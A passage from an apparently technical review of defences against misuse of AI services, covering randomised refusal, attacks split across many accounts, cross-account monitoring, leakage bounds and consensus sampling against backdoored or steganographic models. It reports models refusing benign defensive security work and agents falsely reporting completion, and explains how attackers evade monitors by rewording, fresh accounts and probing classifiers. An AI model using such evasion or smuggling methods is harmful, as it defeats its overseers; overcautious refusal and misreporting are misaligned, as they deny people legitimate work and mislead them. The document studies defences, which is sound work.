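Randomised refusal blocks more benign requests than an ideal defender for the same protection because it doesn't target the parts that matter. Suppose each task has four equally popular parts, and the service makes one random decision for each part and reuses it. If it answers each part with probability t, the attacker gets all four with probability t⁴. Reducing that to 10% requires a t of 0.56, which blocks 44% of benign requests, while the ideal defender blocks 22.5%. However, randomised refusal needs no list of dangerous tasks and no way of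 recognising their parts.

The ideal defender does much better when it can recognise benign users. If the benign requests for each part come from one stable, familiar group and the attacker always uses a new account, the defender can block newcomers. In the study, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking only about 0.80% of matched requests.

### Retries and feedback

That advantage disappears once blocked users can try again. Sun and colleagues extend the formula to R attempts per part. Write β for the share of benign requests that the defender may block, counting retries, and c for the share that full protection would block if nobody retried. The lowest achievable success rate becomes:

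1 − β / ( c × [R − (R − 1)β] ), or 0 if this is negative

With c at 17.54% and β at 5%, attacks succeed at least 71% of the time with one attempt, 85% with two and 94% with five. In the favourable case where benign users are recognisable, a budget of 1% stops every attack limited to one attempt, but 37% of attacks succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

The limit depends on R partly because of how blocks are counted. The best policy in the proof stores its toss and blocks all R attempts at the chosen part. Blocked benign users retry too, so each uses up R blocks of the defender's budget instead of one. If the operator counts benign users who never get an answer, rather than blocked requests, the limit no longer depends on R. This is a good argument for storing tosses, at least where the service can recognise a retry.

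If each attempt at a part gets a new, independent random draw with the same chance r of getting through, an attacker who needs n parts and tries each one R times obtains them all with probability [1 − (1 − r)^R]^n. At r = 0.044, an attacker who tries each of four parts fifty times has a 64% chance of obtaining all four.

Attackers can also learn which kinds of request get through. In simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm using only whether the service allowed or blocked each request reached a median success rate of 99.4%, against 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted. Adapting doesn't help against a service that refuses every request with the same probability, because no way of presenting a request works better than another. This is a strength of randomised refusal, but it doesn't stop an attacker from continuing to try.

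### Ten policies tested

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, from no defence at all to one with perfect knowledge of which part each request would supply. A policy could block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks within those limits. These are some of the results on the main test tasks, with one attempt per part:

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
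|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Classifier of words and characters | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Matching to known parts, with a running record | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect recognition, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

When the task families were new to the defences and there were many benign requests for the same parts, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks after one attempt and all of them after two. Attackers with new accounts always succeeded against the policy with perfect recognition when it kept a separate record for each group of linkable accounts. The defences had no information about who would combine the answers.

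The results for the four judge-based defences deserve some caution because all four used the same model, which had only 2 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably recognise dangerous combinations better, but under the study's assumptions that wouldn't make the defences workable, since even perfect recognition required blocking over a fifth of matched requests.

Those assumptions are more open to question. The tasks are synthetic, language models wrote the matched requests, and nobody knows how often real users ask for the same parts as attackers. The share of requests blocked also depends on which benign requests are counted. In one of the simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061% of benign traffic, so the policy with perfect recognition would have blocked about 0.016% of all benign requests. Sun and colleagues reject this measure because adding unrelated traffic lowers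 the blocked share for any defence. They are right that it hides which users are affected, but an operator might still accept a heavy loss of service for a very small group of users to stop the attacks.

### Monitoring across accounts

Real attackers may leave traces that the theory assumes are absent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for them. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews its requests together to determine whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

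The monitor modestly outperformed a standard one that reads each conversation separately. With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of benign conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate of benign refusals. Both did better with ten benign conversations for every harmful one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their monitor doesn't solve the problem. Six people tested it for two months and found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups and delay its detection, much as rewording defeats a remembered toss.

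Sun and colleagues adapted this design for their own test, where the only setting within the limits blocked nothing. This is compatible with the monitor's original result, because the benign traffic in that test was ordinary coding and web use, whereas Sun and colleagues included benign users who wanted the same parts as the attacker. Their version of the monitor also used a weaker judge.

*Magnet* (2026) reports fewer refusals when an attacker splits a task's requests across separate sessions, but no meaningful gain against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. The case for monitoring by person or organisation therefore depends on the models where splitting does help.

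Such monitoring also reduces users' privacy. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for those that share a hidden goal, even if their wording differs. The service would have to store and search sensitive histories, which raises questions of consent, retention and access. The paper therefore offers the method for selecting cases to review, not as a complete defence. Randomised refusal needs some history only if tosses are remembered rather than fresh, and a toss shared by all accounts can be stored without recording who asked.

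### Identity checks and a price per attempt

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs either outside evidence about who is pooling answers or a real obstacle to creating new identities and retrying. Both would help randomised refusal. Suppose an identity check limits each person to three accounts, and each account gets one remembered toss per question. At t = 0.044, a person has a 13% chance of seeing a given answer and about a 0.03% chance of collecting four needed answers. With fifty accounts, the chance of collecting all four is 64%.

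Reliable identities would also let the service keep a leakage budget for each person. If it sets t from the ceiling, it can limit a user to 1 nat about a harmful question by refusing related questions after ten attempts at 0.1 nats each. It would still have to recognise which questions are related, and the cut-off would affect benign users studying the same subject.

An identity check doesn't stop several verified people from sharing what they learn. Ten people with one account each have the same chances of getting an answer as one person with ten accounts, but the check makes them easier to trace and ban. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, whose uplift study is also titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), cite a campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved. They suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain,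 for instance with stronger identity or payment checks.

Whether a price deters an attacker depends on what the answers are worth to them. At t = 0.044, an attacker needs about 23 tosses on average for each answer, or 91 for four. If every toss requires a new account that costs $5, four answers cost about $455. That would deter someone who expects to make $100 from a fraud, but not someone who expects $10,000. Charging for accounts rather than questions burdens benign users less, because they pay once while an attacker pays for every new toss. This works only if the service stores the result of each toss, since otherwise an attacker can keep trying from one account.

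## What benign users lose

A low release probability protects against malicious users, but the same probability applies to benign users. Glukhov and colleagues prove two results about what benign users lose, one for randomised refusal and one for any method that limits leakage.

### Usefulness falls to the fraction t

Let u(x, y) be the worth of reply y to a benign user who asked question x, and let p(y) be the chance that the model drafts y. If a safe reply is worth nothing, then:

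expected usefulness = t × Σ_y p(y) u(x, y) + (1 − t) × 0

The sum is the usefulness of the service without random refusal, so users keep exactly the fraction t of that usefulness. At t = 0.044 they lose 95.6% of it. The fraction is the same for every question and for any way of valuing replies. It is also the same under the corrected version of the published definition, because a model's own empty replies are worth nothing too.

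The published rule uses a single t, so someone who wants a soup recipe loses as much as someone who asks how to win a stranger's trust. Setting a separate t for each topic helps most people. If 99% of benign questions concern topics where t can safely be 1, total usefulness falls by only about 1%. But people who ask about the remaining topics still lose 95.6% of the usefulness.

Assuming that a safe reply is worth nothing can understate what benign users lose. Suppose an answer is worth $10 to a user and each empty reply wastes 50 cents of their time. At t = 0.044, the user would gain 44 cents and lose 48 on average, so they would be better off not asking. The assumption can also overstate the loss, since someone who can find a recipe on another website loses very little. Malicious users may have other sources as well.

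The theorem measures the value of each reply separately, which understates the loss when a task needs several answers. A user who needs three answers, two of which are useless without the third, has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of getting all three at t = 0.044. A program that needs ten answers in a row would succeed half the time only if t were at least 0.93.

### A ceiling for any method

The second result is for users who want information, and it measures usefulness in nats. Write W for the answer a benign user wants, X for the answer to a harmful question and Y for the reply that the service sends. For any method that keeps expected leakage about X to ε or less:

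I(W; Y) ≤ ε + H(W | X) + J

- I(W; Y) is the mutual information between the reply and what the user wants to know.
- H(W | X) is the conditional entropy, the average number of nats that someone who already knows X still lacks about W.
- J is the information that the reply gives about harmless answers to the harmful question. It is the same sum as leakage, taken over the permissible answers.

The proof has three steps:

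1. What a reply reveals about W can't exceed what it reveals about W and X together, which is I(X; Y) + I(W; Y | X).
2. The second part, the information about W for someone who knows X, is at most H(W | X), because nobody can learn more than they lack.
3. The first part is leakage plus J, and leakage is at most ε.

A reply can therefore be very useful only if the harmful knowledge doesn't settle what the user wants to know, or if the reply steers an adversary towards harmless conclusions.

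### Separate and shared knowledge

Suppose a harmful question asks which of four frauds works, and the four answers are equally likely and all impermissible. J is then zero, and a limit of 0.1 nats gives a release probability of 0.072, as in the earlier four-option example.

Suppose a benign user wants to know which of eight buses goes to the hospital. Knowing about the frauds doesn't help with this, so H(W | X) is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The ceiling is higher, at 2.18 nats, so the theorem allows a complete answer. Randomised refusal with a single t delivers only 0.072 × 2.08, or 0.15 nats. Limiting leakage doesn't require this loss, which comes entirely from using the same t for every question.

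Suppose a bank trainer wants to know which fraud works in order to warn customers. The useful knowledge W and the harmful knowledge X are then the same, so H(W | X) is zero and the trainer can receive at most 0.1 nats on average, or 7.2% of the full answer. Randomised refusal delivers exactly that much, so no other method can give the trainer more within the same limit.

The term J matters when some answers are harmless. Suppose only fraud A is impermissible. The service answers correctly when B, C or D works, and names one of those three at random when A works. A user who hears "B" now gives B a probability of 75% and A 25%. The probability of A hasn't changed, so the leakage is zero, but the user has gained 0.75 × ln 3, or 0.82 nats. However, whenever A is the fraud that works, the service gives everyone a false answer, and the trainer warns customers about the wrong fraud.

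Glukhov and colleagues note that such steering may be difficult, depending on what adversaries already believe. Suppose a swindler assigns probabilities of 25% to A, 60% to B, 10% to C and 5% to D. If the service names D, the swindler suspects a lie because D seemed so unlikely, and raises the probability of A to 62.5%.

### An error in the published minimum

The published theorem takes the smallest value of H(W | X) + J over all harmful questions and all adversary priors. Minimising over questions is sound, because each harmful question sets its own ceiling and the reply must stay below all of them. Minimising over priors is unsound, because the proof treats W, X and Y as parts of one joint distribution and so only covers adversaries who share the benign user's beliefs.

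Suppose again that only A is impermissible and that the trainer considers all four frauds equally likely. A truthful answer gives the trainer 1.39 nats and leaks 0.35, so a service with a leakage limit of 0.35 can always show it. An adversary who is already 97% sure of B, with 1% on each of the others, would gain 0.12 nats about harmless answers. If H(W | X) is zero because the trainer and the adversary are asking the same question, the published formula caps the trainer's gain at 0.35 + 0.12, or 0.47 nats, but the trainer gets about three times as much. Restricting the formula to adversaries who share the trainer's beliefs corrects this, and the theorem's main lesson still holds.

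### Tossing for part of an answer

The other two terms come from privacy theory. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, study how to publish useful data while revealing at most ε about private data. They prove that the published data can reveal at most ε + H(W | X) about the useful data. Their formula has no J because their limit counts information about every possible secret, harmless or not.

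They also show when this ceiling is attainable, and one such case is when the useful data fully determine the private data. Suppose one of four frauds works, either by phone or by post, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The harmful question is which fraud works, and a benign user wants to know both the fraud and the channel. The service can always name the channel, which reveals nothing about the fraud, and name the fraud with probability 0.072. The user gains 0.69 nats from the channel and an average of 0.10 from the fraud, for a total of 0.79. Randomised refusal of the whole answer would provide 0.15 nats for the same leakage, less than a fifth as much.

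Zamani and colleagues use this general method. They start with a reply that is independent of the secret, then add randomised response to release a controlled amount of the secret. This is the most promising improvement on randomised refusal, but the service must separate the harmful part of an answer from the rest, and in a paragraph of advice both may be in the same sentence. The rest must also reveal nothing about the secret, but it would reveal something if one of the frauds worked mostly by phone.

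Correlation of this kind can make the ceiling unattainable. Suppose the useful fact and the harmful fact are each equally likely to be yes or no, and they agree nine times out of ten. With no leakage allowed, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.33 nats, but Zamani and colleagues prove that the true maximum is 0.14 nats, even for a service that knows both facts.

### The least that selection must refuse

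A coin refuses safe and risky answers equally often. A service that could tell them apart would refuse far fewer, and Kotte derives the minimum. Let μ be the average risk of all the model's answers, α the average risk allowed among the answers shown, M the largest risk any answer can have, and p the share of answers shown. The shown answers contribute at most αp to the average, and the withheld ones at most M(1 − p):

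μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

Solving for the withheld share gives:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

If the average risk is 0.05, the allowed risk 0.01 and the maximum 1, the service must withhold at least 0.04 / 0.99, or about 4%, of answers. For example, if 500 of 10,000 answers are harmful, withholding 404 of them leaves 96 harmful answers among the remaining 9,596, or about 1%.

The formula holds for any selection rule, even one that uses each answer's true risk. It assumes that α is below M and that μ describes the traffic the service will receive. An operator has to estimate μ, and Kotte's correction for sampling error is large. If the 5% comes from 1,000 test answers, the minimum the operator can claim with 90% confidence drops from 4% to about 0.1%.

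To reach the minimum, the service needs a score that ranks answers perfectly by risk, and enough answers must have the maximum risk. In one of Kotte's examples, risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the allowed average is 0.25. The formula gives a minimum of 33%, but even a service that ranks answers perfectly has to withhold half of them.

If the score has no relation to risk, the service can never meet the target while showing anything. This applies to randomised refusal, because a coin leaves the average risk of the shown answers at 5% however few it shows. The leakage limit is easier to satisfy because it averages over all questions and counts each refusal as zero. These are the refusal rates for the same example under both kinds of average:

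| Method | Average over answers shown | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 4.04% | 4.00% |
| Coin that ignores risk | 100% | 80% |

The 80% comes from 1 − α/μ. Kotte also tested whether that expression gives the lowest possible refusal rate and found that an ideal selector could refuse less in 156 of 159 cases.

The gap between 4% and 80% is what benign users lose when refusals ignore content, but a real service could recover only part of it because its selector would make mistakes. Where benign and malicious users send identical requests, as in the study of many accounts by Sun and colleagues, even a selector that recognises dangerous requests perfectly would block many requests from benign users.

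Kotte studies wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and in the rest of the paper examines when an operator can certify an error target from a sample. Kotte compares three tests: Hoeffding's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality that accounts for how much the errors vary, and a betting test in which a notional stake grows as evidence builds up that the error rate is below the target. Of 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, all with targets of 20% or less, the tests certified 51, 72 and 80 respectively. For looser targets, Kotte proves where Hoeffding's inequality starts to certify cases that Bernstein's can't.

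The minimum withholding rate explains many of the failures. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so meeting an error target of 10% would require withholding at least 78% of their answers. Kotte also proves that an operator can combine several confidence scores without losing the guarantee, provided the combination is learned from separate data. In the experiments, combining scores never achieved certification in a case where the best single score had failed to.

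### Tossing the coin only for flagged questions

A service can refuse fewer benign questions by having a classifier read each question and refusing at random only among those it flags. If the classifier flags 0.5% of benign questions and the service answers those with probability t = 0.044, it refuses 0.5% × 0.956, or about 0.48%, of benign questions. That is one in 209, compared with 22 in 23 when random refusal applies to every question. In Kotte's example, this design reaches the minimum with a perfect classifier, which flags the 5% of answers that are harmful. The service then shows 19% of those and all the others.

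With an imperfect classifier, however, the worst-case bound is gone. The service answers any harmful question that the classifier misses in full. If such an answer leaks 2.25 nats and the limit is 0.1, the results are:

| Harmful questions flagged | Average leakage per harmful question (nats) | Leakage from a missed question (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | none missed |
| 99% | 0.12 | 2.25 |
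| 95% | 0.21 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 2.25 |

The middle column is less reassuring than it looks because it describes malicious users who ask typical harmful questions. Inferential adversaries ask innocent-looking questions, so the classifier is most likely to miss the questions that randomised refusal was meant to cover. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI agents, whose refusals depend so heavily on the wording of a request that they may refuse routine research and miss a hazard inside a data file.

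Randomly refusing unflagged questions as well would restore the bound only if t were as low for them as for flagged questions. At t = 0.5, benign users would lose half of the service's usefulness, and a harmful question that wasn't flagged would still leak 1.1 nats on average.

At such a low t, the coin changes little compared with blocking every flagged question. The classifier flags 5,000 out of a million benign questions. A block refuses all of them, while the coin lets 220 through, along with 4.4% of the flagged harmful questions. The coin is more useful for mildly sensitive topics. If no answer on a topic can leak more than 0.2 nats, a t of 0.5 meets the limit, and a block would refuse twice as many questions as necessary.

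Randomising refusals only for flagged prompts also helps an attacker learn which wordings the classifier flags. Suppose an attacker thinks a wording has an even chance of being flagged. If the service answers, the chance that the wording went unflagged rises to 96%, and the attacker can try similar wordings next.

### Unequal treatment

If t is 0.044 and thirty trainee care workers ask the same question, they can expect one or two answers between them. In one sense this is fair, because everyone has the same chance and the service doesn't judge anyone by their name, job or way of writing. But the 28 or 29 who are refused did nothing different from those who got answers. The service can't give them a reason, and they have no mistake to appeal against.

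Selective refusals can be arbitrary too. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes three test cases with the same diagnosis, of which Anthropic's model answered two and refused one. A developer can look for and correct such inconsistencies in a filter, but randomised refusal is inconsistent by design, and correcting that would remove the protection.

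Retrying helps persistent attackers more than honest users. If the service makes a fresh toss for each attempt, a care worker who gives up after three attempts has a 13% chance of an answer, while an attacker whose program tries fifty times has a 90% chance. Remembering the first toss removes the attacker's advantage, but a benign user who loses that toss cannot get the answer from the service, however good their reason.

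Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that a person can reword a refused question or do the work by hand, but an automated agent working for a benign user may fail silently and report that it has finished. An empty string makes this more likely, because a program that asks for a list of faults could take a blank reply to mean there are none. A fixed message saying that the service withheld the answer at random would be safer and would leak no more than an empty string, as long as the service uses it only for random refusals.

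Using a single t for all questions reduces usefulness by the same proportion for every user. Varying t by topic, or refusing at random only when a question is flagged, greatly reduces the total loss but concentrates it on people who work in sensitive fields. Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of benign questions, all from 2% of users, who ask as many questions as anyone else. It then flags a quarter of those users' questions, and the service refuses 24% of everything they ask, although it refuses only 0.48% of benign questions overall.

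Existing safeguards already refuse some kinds of benign request much more often than others. Campbell and colleagues studied requests from students defending computer networks in a competition, and found that models from 2024 refused 44% of requests about securing a system but none about reading its logs. The people who lose most may be those whose work prevents harm, such as bank staff who study fraud.

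Attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, but a defender's employer may not allow that. A leakage limit covers only what one service reveals, so it doesn't account for whether an attacker would have found the same answer elsewhere. *RefusalBench* (2026) calls it an open question whether strict refusals on scientific topics prevent meaningful help to attackers or mainly obstruct legitimate research. If attackers have good alternatives and benign users don't, a service could meet its leakage limit and still do more harm than good.

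## Abstaining when models disagree

Randomised refusal denies benign users so many answers because the chance of refusal doesn't depend on what the draft contains. Another family of methods also refuses at random, but sets the chance for each draft according to how likely other models were to write it. The service will probably release a draft if several models might have written it, and will probably withhold it if only one would have.

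Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) designed such a method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* for harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a security hole in a long program. Some hiding schemes come with proofs that inspecting the picture can't reveal the message. Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the picture can still reveal it, because a model that hides a message gives its own picture a far higher probability than ordinary models do.

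### How consensus sampling works

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. "Safe" means that a model is very unlikely to produce a harmful output for the prompt in question. The operator also chooses R, the largest number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it draft an output, y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or parts of words).
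3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and release y with that probability.

If the service doesn't release the draft, it starts again with a new one, and after R failures it abstains.

Suppose there are three models, the operator assumes that two are safe, and R is 5. The prompt has two harmless outputs and one harmful one. Models A and B almost never produce the harmful output, while model C always does:

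| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of release once drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.363 | 69% |
| Harmless 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.297 | 67% |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.340 | 3% |

The chance that one attempt both drafts and releases an output is the average of all the probabilities times the release chance, which leaves just the average of the two lowest. Adding these averages gives Z, the chance that an attempt releases anything:

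Z = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.46

The service abstains if all R attempts fail:

chance of abstaining = (1 − Z)^R = 0.54^5 ≈ 4.6%

A released output is harmful with probability 0.01 / 0.46. The overall chance of a harmful output is therefore 0.954 × 0.01 / 0.46, or about 2.1%. Picking one of the three models at random would produce a harmful output 34% of the time.

### Why the risk stays low

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Let U be the set of all harmful outputs:

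1. In one attempt, the chance of releasing a given output y is the average of the s lowest probabilities for y.
2. That average can't exceed the average over any other s models, including the s models that are safest overall.
3. Adding up over every y in U, the chance that one attempt releases something harmful is at most the average risk of those s models.
4. With R attempts, the chance is at most R times as large.

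In the example, the bound is 5 × 0.01, or 5%, compared with a true figure of 2.1%. The proof holds for any set U, so nobody has to define "harmful" in advance or recognise a harmful output.

The bound is loose when R is large. The exact chance in the example can't exceed 0.01 / 0.46, or 2.2%, no matter how many attempts the service makes. But an operator who doesn't know Z can rely only on the factor R.

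Multiplying the risk by R is acceptable only if the safe models' risk is tiny. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, suggested that attackers might get past the safeguards of then-current models about 5% of the time, and that a guarantee of ten times that risk isn't very useful. The method suits harms that a well-behaved model would almost never cause by accident, such as writing out a particular secret message. If the safe models' risk is one in a trillion and R = 5, the method's risk is at most five in a trillion.

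### How much an unsafe model can smuggle out

The number of attempts, R, also limits how much information the unsafe models can hide in a reply. Kalai and colleagues show that consensus sampling gives the same results as a procedure in which the safe models write R drafts and someone who knows everything about the unsafe models either chooses one or abstains. The unsafe models can affect the result only through this choice among R + 1 options, so they can convey at most log2(R + 1) bits. For R = 5, that is 2.58 bits, or 1.79 nats.

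This bound covers only information that the safe models lack. If the safe models have learned a harmful fact and will output it, all R drafts may contain it.

The extra option in R + 1 is the abstention, which can reveal an answer as the filter that blocked only "yes" did. Suppose a service has two models, with s = 1 and R = 1. One model answers truthfully when asked whether a scheme works, and the other always answers "no". If the scheme doesn't work, the service releases "no". If it does, the models have no output in common and the service abstains. The service never releases a harmful "yes", but a swindler who thought yes and no equally likely learns exactly one bit, which is the most the theorem allows.

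Consensus sampling therefore does not meet the condition that makes refusals uninformative under the randomised refusal rule. It limits how often harmful text appears much more tightly than it limits what a reader can infer.

### When the service abstains

How often the service abstains depends on how far the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Models A and B overlap by 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.01, or 0.91. When two of three models are safe, Kalai and colleagues prove that:

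chance of abstaining ≤ (1 − overlap / 2)^R

In the example this is 0.545^5, or 4.8%, close to the true 4.6%. The overlap is divided by 2 because an unsafe model can give every good output a probability of zero, as model C does, which halves the average of the two lowest probabilities. If the operator sets s = 1, a single hostile model can make the service abstain every time.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule improves on this trade-off. They score a rule by how many times more likely it can make an output than the average of the s safe models does, taking the worst case over all outputs and all choices of which s models are safe. Among rules that never abstain, the lowest possible score is 1/Z, or 2.17 in the example. At R = 5, abstaining 4.6% of the time lowers the score by the same proportion, to 2.07, and any rule that abstains less often must score higher.

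"Optimal" here means best in the worst case over everything the operator doesn't know. A rule could instead take the median of the three probabilities for each output (0.50, 0.40 and 0.01) and rescale these medians to add up to 1. It would never abstain and would produce the harmful output only 1.1% of the time. But if the first output were the harmful one and B and C were the safe models, its score would be 2.20, slightly above 2.17. The median rule does better in the example because of which output is harmful and which models are safe there. Kalai and colleagues use the median to introduce their method, and note that nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently.

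### Two experiments

In the first experiment, each output was a string of 64 bits. One safe source chose each bit with a fair coin, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. An unsafe source fixed as many as 16 of the bits to spell a secret. Across 20,000 trials per setting, the method suppressed long secrets much more than short ones, as the theory predicts, because fair coin flips match a one-bit secret half the time but a 16-bit secret only once in 65,536 strings.

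In the second, an image model called Janus-Pro-7B drew pictures for 30 prompts. Two of the three sources drew normally, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the pictures that contained one. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%:

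| Attempts allowed (R) | Abstained | Abstention predicted by (1 − Z)^R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6.25% |

The prediction takes Z to be one half because both normal sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The experiment therefore avoided the hardest practical problem, getting different models to overlap. The unsafe source was also easy to detect because it assigned its own picture a probability of 1. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it shouldn't be treated as stronger evidence than that.

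### Overlap between real models

Kalai and colleagues describe low overlap as a crucial limitation, since even harmless language models may have very little in common, especially in long texts. Suppose two models differ only in how they choose between two equally good phrasings, with one picking the first phrasing 60% of the time and the other picking it 40% of the time. They overlap by 80% on one such choice, but by about 4% after 100 independent choices.

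If a third model is hostile, Z is only 0.022. The service would need about 135 attempts to keep its abstention rate below 5%, and a harmful output could be 43 times as likely as under the safe models. Real models may do better, because a good model tends to keep to a style once it has started. Overlap is also much higher for short, tightly specified answers such as yes or no.

One proposed remedy is to build the models around a small, trusted one. Large models could give it hints and check its output, while the small model would do the writing. Another remedy is to multiply every release probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, which makes abstention much rarer but lets through L more bits.

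Two other limits apply however well the models overlap. The bounds hold for each prompt separately, so leakage adds up over repeated use, as it does for randomised refusal. And if every model produces harmful output for a prompt, the combination will too. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in one model, than against jailbreaks. With three models and s = 2, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them.

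### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. The version published in 2026 appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The first R attempts are the same as before, except that the service keeps each rejected draft. If all R attempts fail, it does the following:

1. It keeps the s drafts that had the highest chance of release, or all R drafts if R is smaller than s.
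2. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that any models gave it.
3. It releases the draft with the largest sum.

The aim is to stop hostile models from vetoing good answers by giving them a probability of zero. But the last step favours drafts that are very likely under a few models, and a hostile model can easily give a harmful draft a high probability. In the three-model example, model C gives the harmful output a probability of 1, so that output has the largest sum and is chosen whenever it is one of the two drafts kept. If the service keeps repeated drafts as separate entries, this happens in 36% of the cases where all five attempts fail. The overall chance of a harmful output then rises from 2.1% to 3.7%, while the chance of abstention falls from 4.6% to zero.

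With R = 1, the change is much worse. The service drafts one output and releases it whether or not it passes, so the chance of a harmful output is 34%, the same as when picking a model at random. Ordinary consensus sampling with R = 1 would abstain 54% of the time and release the harmful output 1% of the time.

The risk bound for the new method has an extra term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

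Here ρ is the chance that the output is harmful when all R attempts have failed. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. However, (1 − Z)^R is also the rate at which ordinary consensus sampling abstains, which was between 72% and 83% in the paper's experiments. At such rates the extra term can be far larger than the rest of the bound.

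Those experiments built the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models and simulated unsafe models by distorting them. They counted how often the final answer came from a safe model, with abstentions counting as failures. The share that came from unsafe models follows by subtraction:

| Setting | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
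| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

The paper reports this as a fivefold rise in safety, which is true only if an abstention is as bad as an unsafe answer. Users received answers from unsafe models up to about twice as often as before, but a larger share of the answers they received came from safe models (68% under collusion, up from 9%). The new method is better for an operator who has to answer every question, but worse for one who would rather abstain than pass on an unsafe model's answer. The experiments recorded only which model wrote each answer, so these figures don't measure how many answers were harmful.

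The paper also describes two additions. In the first, if someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the service identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In simulations, this picked out an unsafe model about 90% of the time. In the second, the service tosses a fair coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or release a rejected draft. In the three-model example, the coin toss would lower the chance of a harmful output from 3.7% to 2.9%, with a 2.3% chance of abstaining.

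### The copyright rule behind the method

Consensus sampling grew out of work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to keep a model from reproducing a work in its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" one that never had access to that work. A model is near access-free, within b bits, if for every prompt x, every copyrighted work and every set of outputs U:

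chance of U from the model ≤ 2^b × chance of U from the safe model

A model that was not trained on a particular novel is astronomically unlikely to reproduce a page of it by chance, so the probability of copying stays very small even when b is fairly large.

To achieve this, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For each output they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose each model recites a memorised work half the time and otherwise writes the same ordinary text as the other model. Neither model recites the other's work, so the lower probability is zero for both works and the combined model never produces them. Every ordinary output becomes twice as likely as it was under either model, so b is 1.

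They also give a version in which a model trained on all the data writes a draft. The service accepts the draft only if that model gives it at most 2^b times the probability that each of the two models trained on half the data gives it. Otherwise the service generates another draft. If it accepts a share ν of drafts, the guarantee loosens from b to b + log2(1/ν) bits.

In a test with small images, two pictures that stood in for copyrighted works made up about 2% of the training data. With b set to 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of drafts, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. A factor of 2^500 still gives a useful bound because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a given image by accident with a probability of about 2^−7680. In a text experiment with a 350-million-parameter model, b averaged 0.228 per token, about 7% of the uncertainty in each token.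 The combined model predicted text slightly better than the two it came from.

These figures suit copyright because protected passages are long. If the averages held for every token, the chance of copying a 100-token passage would be about 2^23 × 2^−323, or 2^−300. But a harmful answer may be a single word, which a safe model could produce by chance. Copyright law also protects only the wording of a work, not its ideas, whereas an operator concerned about inferential adversaries wants to withhold the ideas themselves. The method does not block a harmful fact that appears in both halves of the data.

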